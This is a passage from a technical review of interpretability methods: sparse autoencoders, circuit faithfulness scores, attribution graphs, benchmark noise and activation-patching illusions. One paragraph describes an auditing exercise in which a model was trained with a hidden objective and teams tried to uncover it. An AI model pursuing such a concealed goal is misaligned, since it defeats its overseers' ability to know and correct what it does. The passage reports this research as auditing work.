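| BatchTopK, 20 active latents on average | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries of increasing size | Almost none | 7–9% |

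TopK's near-perfect result in the first column shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features despite superposition. The other designs failed because their training reached a different solution. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer of these alternative solutions. However, TopK also had the most unstable latents in GPT-2, so this result doesn't make it the best choice for language models.

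In the second column, the rarest features occurred in about 3 of every million inputs and the most common in about 6%. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most frequent features. A feature as rare as 3 in a million contributes very little to the average error, so adding a latent for it barely lowers the loss.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added correlated and hierarchical features to make such tests more realistic, and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee accurate latents. It also tested matching pursuit, a stronger encoder that picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. Matching pursuit improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between the features, without learning the features themselves. An encoder that finds better combinations of latents can therefore make a dictionary look more accurate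 than it is.

An SAE can also miss a feature because another one is stronger. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* studied an attention head in GPT-2 small whose queries contain both names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The SAEs found a latent for almost every name in Mary's role, the name the model should produce. Across a wide range of settings, they found latents for at most 22 of the 216 names in John's role. The features for Mary's role were only moderately stronger, but artificially weakening them let the SAEs find more names in John's role.

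As a dictionary gets wider, a larger share of its latents may never activate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were never active, so the largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of inactive latents, and described their set of features as incomplete.

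### What stays in the residual

A dictionary's residual, h − ĥ, is partly predictable from the activation. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts the residual vector with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. Another linear function predicts its squared length with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tend to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

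The linearly predictable part of the residual may come from features the dictionary hasn't learned. If a feature has no latent, its contribution goes into the residual, and a linear function of the activation can often predict it. This fits the finding that the predictable part shrinks in wider dictionaries, while the remainder stays about the same size if the number of active latents doesn't change. But a linear function can also predict dense structure that doesn't break down into a few features at a time, so predictability alone doesn't establish what the residual contains.

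Engels and colleagues reduced even the unpredictable part by using the outputs of SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model.

The evidence for a permanent remainder comes mainly from the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B mentioned earlier. With N latents in the dictionary, the fraction of variance unexplained is approximately

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.22 for a million and 0.19 for a billion. The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation, and a curve that keeps falling could fit the same measurements. The floor also applies to one kind of SAE with about 60 active latents, and the unpredictable part of the error shrinks when more latents can be active.

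In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on pure Gaussian noise and on GPT-2 activations. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the width cuts the error on noise by about 3%, and cuts the part of the GPT-2 error that widening can remove by about 16%. If activations contain a noise-like component, its error could fall so slowly that the error curve seems to have reached a floor while it is still falling.

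Superposition doesn't imply a floor on an SAE's reconstruction error either. The bound on overlaps between feature directions limits how well linear readouts can recover feature values. It doesn't apply to the SAE's residual, because an SAE is nonlinear and the residual measures how well it reconstructs activations.

### Do dictionaries beat simpler tools?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, reported that SAEs had not helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on, but probes that could use only a few SAE latents did worse. SAEs trained on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

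Other comparisons from that year reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues studied probing under four difficult conditions: scarce labels, unbalanced labels, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Shi and colleagues report that probes on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression in all four conditions, although the SAE probes did better on some datasets.

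*AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, also tested steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. Prompting the model for the desired change worked best, and SAEs were not competitive at steering or detecting concepts.

The failures described above help explain these results. A latent that doesn't fire on some instances of its feature is a poor classifier, and a probe on latents can't use information left in the residual.

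Arad and colleagues showed in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that a latent that is active when a concept appears in the input may have little effect on the output. Excluding latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that use labels.

These comparisons all start with a concept that somebody has already named, but Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Engels and colleagues, for example, found the calendar circles by grouping SAE latents, without first deciding to look for days or months. Dictionaries have also done better against alternatives that need no labels. Shi and colleagues report that in one large benchmark, dictionaries beat neurons and principal components at isolating named concepts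 and producing latents that people can describe. The recent results on MLP neurons make that advantage less certain.

In an exercise Anthropic reported in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, analysis of the training data, and tests of the model's behaviour. The exercise shows that SAEs can help when investigators don't know in advance what to look for, but it was not a controlled comparison, so how much SAEs added to the other methods is unclear.

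## How much of a computation does a circuit capture?

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. This faithfulness score, often given as a percentage, is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what replaces the removed parts, and because several different circuits in the same network can score equally well.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

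The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour that researchers can measure on a single next token. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and researchers measure the behaviour as the first logit minus the second. They also choose a baseline input that differs in the relevant respect, here the singular subject in "The key on the cabinet".

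They then replace the output of one part of the network with its value on the baseline and measure the lead again. If the lead hardly changes, they leave the part out. Otherwise they keep it and go on to the parts that feed into it. Each part needs a separate run of the model, which takes a lot of compute when the parts are thousands of dictionary latents. The usual shortcut is to estimate the effects from gradients, which *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes as faster but less accurate.

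Finally, researchers run only the parts they have kept and hold everything else at its baseline value:

faithfulness = lead with only the circuit running ÷ lead of the full model

Suppose the full model's lead is 5, with 3 from the circuit and 2 from the rest of the network. On the singular prompt, the rest of the network contributes −1.

| What replaces the rest's output | Rest adds | Lead of "are" | Score |
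|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the full model runs | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 60% |
| Its mean over equally many singular and plural prompts | 0.5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Its value on the singular prompt (resampling) | −1 | 2 | 40% |

Every row of the table scores the same circuit, so the scores differ only because of the ablation method. Zero ablation removes even what the rest of the model contributes on every prompt, and later layers may never have received an output of zero in training. Mean ablation keeps what all the prompts have in common, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Resampling makes the rest of the model push towards the wrong answer. Some papers also set 0% at the whole model's lead for the right answer on the baseline prompt. If that lead is −4, the score in the last row rises from 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, to (2 + 4) ÷ (5 + 4), or 67%. Scores can exceed 100% when the excluded parts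 normally push against the right answer.

Smaller choices in how faithfulness is measured also affect the score. In 2022 Wang and colleagues reported that their GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John was 87% faithful under mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) found that the score rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. The suggested reason is that a mean over a few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names. If prompts vary independently, an average of four keeps half of the typical variation between them, while an average of 100 keeps a tenth. The score also depended on the order of the names, and was higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and continue with "John gave" than for those that begin "When Mary and John".

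A faithfulness score therefore means little without the exact ablation behind it, and scores from papers with different ablations can't be ranked.

### Several circuits for one network

Even a perfect score doesn't single out one circuit. Take a network that has to decide whether two inputs, x and y, are different, where each is 0 or 1. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)    h₂ = ReLU(y − x)

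h₃ = ReLU(x + y)    h₄ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

The network answers "different" when the output is above 0.25.

| x and y | ½(h₁ + h₂) | ½(h₃ − 2h₄) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1, the other 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gets every answer right if we keep only h₁ and h₂ and set the other two units to zero. The same is true if we keep only h₃ and h₄. These two circuits share no units and describe different algorithms. The first checks whether either input is larger than the other, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. Neither circuit can lose a unit without making mistakes, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them. A search that tries to remove the units in the order h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ ends up with the second circuit, and one that starts with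 h₃ and h₄ ends up with the first.

A more demanding test reveals the problem. When x is 1 and y is 0, removing h₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. The answer stays the same, but if the network consisted only of h₃ and h₄, the output would not change.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively for competing explanations and found many incompatible ones, even for networks with random weights. The paper argues that when a network has several sufficient pathways, the remedy is to ask richer questions about it through more targeted interventions. Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a language model, so it is hard to know how many would pass the usual tests. Often more than one probably would, because language models have backup components.

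*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* treats a circuit as a hypothesis with three parts: the circuit preserves the behaviour, the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and the circuit is minimal. A high score alone doesn't establish all three. In the example above, h₁ and h₂ preserve the behaviour and are minimal, but the behaviour isn't localised in them, since the rest of the network can produce it without them. The paper tested six circuits from the research literature. Those built into a model by hand fully met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

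### What the scores of an attribution graph measure

Attribution graphs don't need a baseline prompt, because they trace influence within a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of that influence avoids error nodes. For each node, the completeness score measures the share of incoming edge strength that comes from latents or input tokens. It averages this share over the graph, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score, described earlier, counts only paths that avoid error nodes all the way from an input token to the output. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for two example graphs of the same prompt on their 18-layer research model.

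| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

One can picture the replacement score as the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at an input token rather than an error node. At each node, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability proportional to the edge's strength. In the first graph, it ends at a token 61% of the time and at an error node 39% of the time. The graph therefore leaves the source of 39% of the influence on the output unexplained.

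That isn't the same as 39% of the model's behaviour. The score ignores the signs of the edges, so two errors that cancel each other both count as missing. A reader also can't tell from an error node's share of influence whether it contains something trivial or the most important step on the prompt.

Path length helps explain why cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones by much more on the replacement score than on the completeness score. If a fifth of each node's input comes from error nodes, a two-step path avoids them with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and a four-step path with probability 0.41. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Combining these lengths with the completeness scores gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This calculation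 is rough and mixes numbers from two prompts, but it suggests that the advantage on the replacement score comes mostly from shorter paths and hardly at all from smaller errors at each step.

Whether shorter paths are better depends on what the model does. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph merges them into latents at the first layer, which makes it much easier to read. But only the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works that way, the cross-layer graph describes it less faithfully despite its higher score.

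People usually read a pruned graph, which captures less of the computation than the full one. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list how completeness falls as the graph shrinks, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues also publish simplified diagrams, which are smaller still. They deliberately don't score these, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but boring, such as latents that recognise a maths problem. Leaving those parts out is reasonable in a diagram meant to communicate one finding, but the version most readers see therefore has no faithfulness score.

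Some omissions don't lower either score. The graphs leave out the frozen attention patterns and also the latents that are inactive on the prompt, although that inactivity may be what matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for "can't answer" are suppressed when a question contains a familiar name. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why those latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which only works if someone already suspects what to compare.

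The most practical measure of success is how often researchers learn something from a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying insight, so other researchers might have reached a different figure.

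One success is the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", in which latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and these combine with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model does reason in two steps, but that isn't the whole computation. A failure to find a mechanism is harder to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found latents for a rhyming word that the model had chosen before starting the line. In the others, the absence of such latents could mean either that the model hadn't planned ahead or that the transcoder had no latent for the planned word.

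### Exact by construction

The substitute model behind an attribution graph matches the original model's output exactly because error nodes restore whatever the transcoders miss. The match would be just as exact if the transcoders produced zero on every input, since the error nodes would then contain the entire output of every MLP. Exact agreement on the prompt therefore shows that the error terms were calculated correctly, but it is no evidence that the latents describe what the model does.

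Error nodes can carry much of the information a circuit needs. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and found that removing the error nodes of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the circuits. Removing these nodes is especially damaging because later layers lose information that may have come from any earlier layer.

Running the transcoders without any correction is a much harder test. When run this way, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model 50% of the time. Agreement on ordinary text would be higher, because they tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

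Errors compound in such a run because each layer's mistakes change the input to the next. The transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, but now receive activations that the original would never have produced. Suppose each of 17 layers multiplies the error it receives by a fixed factor, then adds a 5% error in the same direction. The final error is 42% if the factor is 0.9, 85% if it is 1, and 203% if it is 1.1. The size of the final error therefore depends heavily on whether later layers dampen or amplify earlier errors.

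Something similar happens when researchers keep the error nodes but change a latent. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That is fairly good, but even with the best possible scaling, it leaves 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the squared size of the original model's effect unexplained. Over more layers, the predicted direction gradually worsened, and the predicted size could be very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that freezing the denominators that rescale the stream causes the errors in size.

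The graphs are still useful for deciding which latents to examine. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. But a long chain of steps in a graph is less trustworthy than a single edge.

Part of the agreement in the published intervention tests is also guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues usually hold the activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer have to match the graph, whatever the model would have done on its own. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output, as with Sacramento.

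### Circuits on realistic tasks

Most circuits described so far explain a model's prediction of one token on a short, tidy prompt. Researchers have tried to go beyond such cases in 2026, with mixed results.

One approach is to explain only part of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) studied how training a model to reason at length had changed its MLPs. The researchers put the earlier model's MLPs back into the reasoning model and trained a small transcoder alongside each one to approximate the difference in output. On the reasoning model's own text, the hybrid's next-token predictions differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time without transcoders, and 9.2% of the time with transcoders that had ten active latents per token. The hybrids with transcoders stayed coherent for thousands of tokens.

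Errors also compounded less. Replacing fewer layers always brought the output closer to the original, which suggests that later transcoders weren't correcting errors from earlier ones. Hu and colleagues trained all the transcoders while they ran together, which probably helped. The task was also easier because the original MLPs, which remained unexplained, still did most of the computation.

Hu and colleagues then traced the reasoning model's use of words like "wait" to about 5,600 latents, roughly 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses and reduced its accuracy only slightly. This is a good result for controlling the model's hesitation, but it is less complete as an explanation, because the hesitation depends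 largely on computation in the old MLPs and 5,600 latents are far too many to read one by one.

Arora and colleagues, working with the research lab Transluce, traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead of using dictionaries. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. On the question about Dallas, small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error, so the graph needs no error nodes for the MLPs, but it still lacks whatever a researcher prunes.

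Ameisen and colleagues earlier found that neurons made much worse graphs than transcoders. But they selected neurons by activity, while Arora and colleagues selected them by estimated effect on the output. A very active neuron may have little effect on a given answer, so the earlier comparison probably made neurons look worse than they are. However, both of the tasks Arora and colleagues used have short prompts and one clear answer.

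In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the time it chose an action that wasn't on the list. Often it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

One study looked for attention heads and MLPs responsible for a model's invented actions. The best of many interventions strengthened all the heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Another combination fixed 5.9% and broke 27.6%. Interfering with single components produced invalid actions unlike the model's own. Amplifying one MLP tenfold gave strings of nonsense, whereas the model had invented plausible names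 such as "Search make, model, or keyword". These interventions scale entire heads and layers, so they don't rule out a circuit made of smaller parts.

The usual method also lacked a suitable baseline. Changing one word in "The keys on the cabinet" gives a matching prompt with a different answer, but two steps of a web agent differ in the page, the task and the history of earlier actions. Aghzal and colleagues tried removing the model's correct choice from the list of actions, but this led to an invented action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged too far to compare.

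Scrambling the whole action list showed that the model relies on the list, but not which of the list's properties it uses. This reliance also varied between steps, since in about half of the valid steps the model had already used the same element and could recover its name from the history. A circuit that explained one step might therefore not explain the next.

A linear probe did better at the practical task. Before the model had written anything, the probe predicted whether it would invent an action with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the direction of a probe at a later token fixed 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect.

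## How can a wrong explanation pass its tests?

A test is informative only if wrong explanations tend to fail it. One way to check this is to run the test on something known to be wrong or meaningless, such as a random direction or a network that has learned nothing. Several common interpretability tests give these high scores.

### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to interpret a neuron or a latent is to read the inputs on which it is most active. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) checked this method on the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. For single coordinates of this vector, two annotators looked for a pattern shared by the ten sentences with the highest values. They also judged the top ten sentences for random directions and sets of ten random sentences, without knowing whether a set was random.

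| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as coordinates, so a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that the network uses that direction as a unit. These coordinates are not MLP neurons, so the result doesn't settle the dispute about MLP neurons. The last row also shows the risk of relying on a single annotator, who on average found a pattern in about a third of the random sets.

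The patterns in the top examples were mostly real. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often alike. But the pattern for a given coordinate depends on the collection of text. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked what songs mean. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents and other objects. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

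### Scores that random directions can match

Automated interpretability replaces human annotators with language models. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, one model describes a latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples. Another model uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of the passages do, so guessing scores 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In a single run, the constrained SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. The researchers conclude that such scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

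However, these constrained directions can still line up with a feature almost 30 times better than chance. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn.

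Korznikov and colleagues varied the limit for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, which shows how much the movement matters. The table also includes their results for directions that could not move at all. The editing test changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example. The model should still say that people in Paris speak French.

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest possible new component | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
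|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1, frozen | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score drops clearly only when the directions are almost or completely fixed, so this test detects learned directions, but not very sensitively. The probing score hardly depends on whether the directions are learned. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label by chance. The editing test also fails at another layer of the same model, where ordinary and frozen SAEs all scored about 0.5.

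Another control is to train an ordinary SAE on a transformer with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used this control and found what its title states. This can happen because the activations of an untrained transformer still depend on the words in the text. A latent that responds to one word can therefore get an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing.

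Tests work better when they measure something the network had to learn. For the chess models described earlier, Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage of the board's properties, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on an untrained transformer. On reconstructing the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

A test on a known circuit also distinguishes trained SAEs from SAEs with frozen random directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* used the GPT-2 task about Mary and John to test whether changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of replacing an activation with one from a different prompt. According to Shi and colleagues, the frozen SAEs did markedly worse than the trained ones. The limit on the number of changes probably matters, because it takes many random directions to approximate one useful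 direction.

### How noisy are the benchmarks?

Developers of new SAE designs usually compare them on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of the tests. It first runs each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores is noise.

If a score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s estimated from five runs, a difference has to exceed 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s, to be reliable at the 95% level.

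| Test | Average score | Noise, as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

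By this standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 on automated interpretability is probably real, although the noise in that experiment may have been different.

Training adds more noise. The audit also compared four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and 4 of those 7 measure only reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed. A developer who trains each variant once could easily pick one that scored best by chance.

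The audit advises against using two of the tests at all:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession. It then checks that this harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

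When these tests delete 500 latents, SAEs score worse the longer they train. The audit also used synthetic data with known features to test SAEs, including an ideal one with exact activations and a quarter of the true directions. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of 10 latents, ranked this ideal SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. At the same setting, targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

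A test with low noise can still be invalid. The audit could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against known features, because its synthetic data involve no text or language model. Korznikov and colleagues' constrained SAEs came closest to ordinary SAEs on these same two tests. Probing did track the true directions, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

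### Variance and effect on the output

Reconstruction scores have little noise, but a direction's variance may not match its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case that Braun and colleagues found in 2024. At one place in a language model, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output, except at the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

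The J-lens ranks directions by their effect on the output instead. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in the 2026 report on a "global workspace" whose main result appeared at the start. For each token t in the vocabulary, the J-lens vector is the direction described there, which most raises the token's chance:

jₜ = average over contexts of ∂(likelihood of producing t now or later) ÷ ∂h

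There are more token vectors than dimensions, so some combination of these vectors can reproduce any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the combinations that use only a few vectors, all with positive weights.

To find a vector for a concept, they take the activation on "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtract the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split this vector v into a J-space part and a remainder r:

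v = a₁j₁ + a₂j₂ + … + a₁₆j₁₆ + r, with every a at least 0

The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance but had most of the effect when the model had to name a category. Swapping it for another concept's first part worked on 59% of trials, and swapping the J-lens vectors themselves worked on 88%.

This result is partly built into the method, because J-lens vectors are selected for their effect on which words the model produces and so should change which category it names. It is more surprising that they need so little variance to do this. The remaining variance may still matter for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues found that SAE latents outside J-space mostly represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping, which a test about naming a category would hardly detect. The J-lens can also miss effects that a small change doesn't reveal, and the choice of 16 vectors is somewhat arbitrary.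 The report also didn't test whether SAE reconstructions lose the J-space part of an activation.

Even a latent with the right direction may have no effect, because it may stay inactive when its feature is present. In a toy experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Bal (2026) examined 22 features whose directions a dictionary had recovered with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the matching latents were inactive whenever their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

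### When a patch creates the effect it measures

Causal tests seem safer because they change the network and observe what happens. But a change can also affect the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To test whether a direction v of length 1 holds a feature, researchers run the network on input B but give the activation the value along v that it had on input A:

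h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

If the output changes as it would if the feature had changed, they conclude that v represents the feature. Makelov and colleagues give a counterexample with three hidden units. The network copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)    output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only unit h₃ transmits the input's value to the output. Unit h₁ changes with the input but does not affect the output, and unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

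| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The value of h₁ differs by 4 between the two inputs, so the value along v differs by 4/√2. Patching adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The 2 added to h₁ has no effect, but the 2 added to h₂ raises the output by 4. The patch has taken information from h₁, which does not affect the output, and sent it through h₂, which is normally dormant. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output, but patching along v passes the test as well as patching h₃ does.

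MLP layers can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a direction that encodes whether the name Mary or John came first. They searched in the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

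| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the optimiser found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches agree. In the MLP, the direction seems to work, but most of its effect depends on a part that later layers can't read, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the prediction of the right name. These results come from new names and sentence templates, so testing on new sentences didn't expose the problem. A random control did expose it, because Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

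They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that don't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They show that removing the disconnected part would lead researchers to reject even h₃ in the toy network. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a change 20% as large as the original effect. In general, some variation in activations has no effect on later computation, so a direction that the network uses can also have a disconnected part.

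Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the original answer's lead is significant for a single component, since three such components could change the answer. In the experiments on facts, they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may have learned only to return the other answer.

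The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not enough by itself as a test. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the roles of the units in the toy network are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange them. But the objections don't explain why the search also succeeds in an MLP with random weights. The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found in the residual stream produced the expected answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the one in the MLP.

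Patching the whole component as well is therefore a useful check. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, either another part of the component normally cancels that direction's effect or the one-direction patch has activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues doubt that exact cancellation is common, because they expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two parts of the network that communicate a feature.

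### Explanations as estimates

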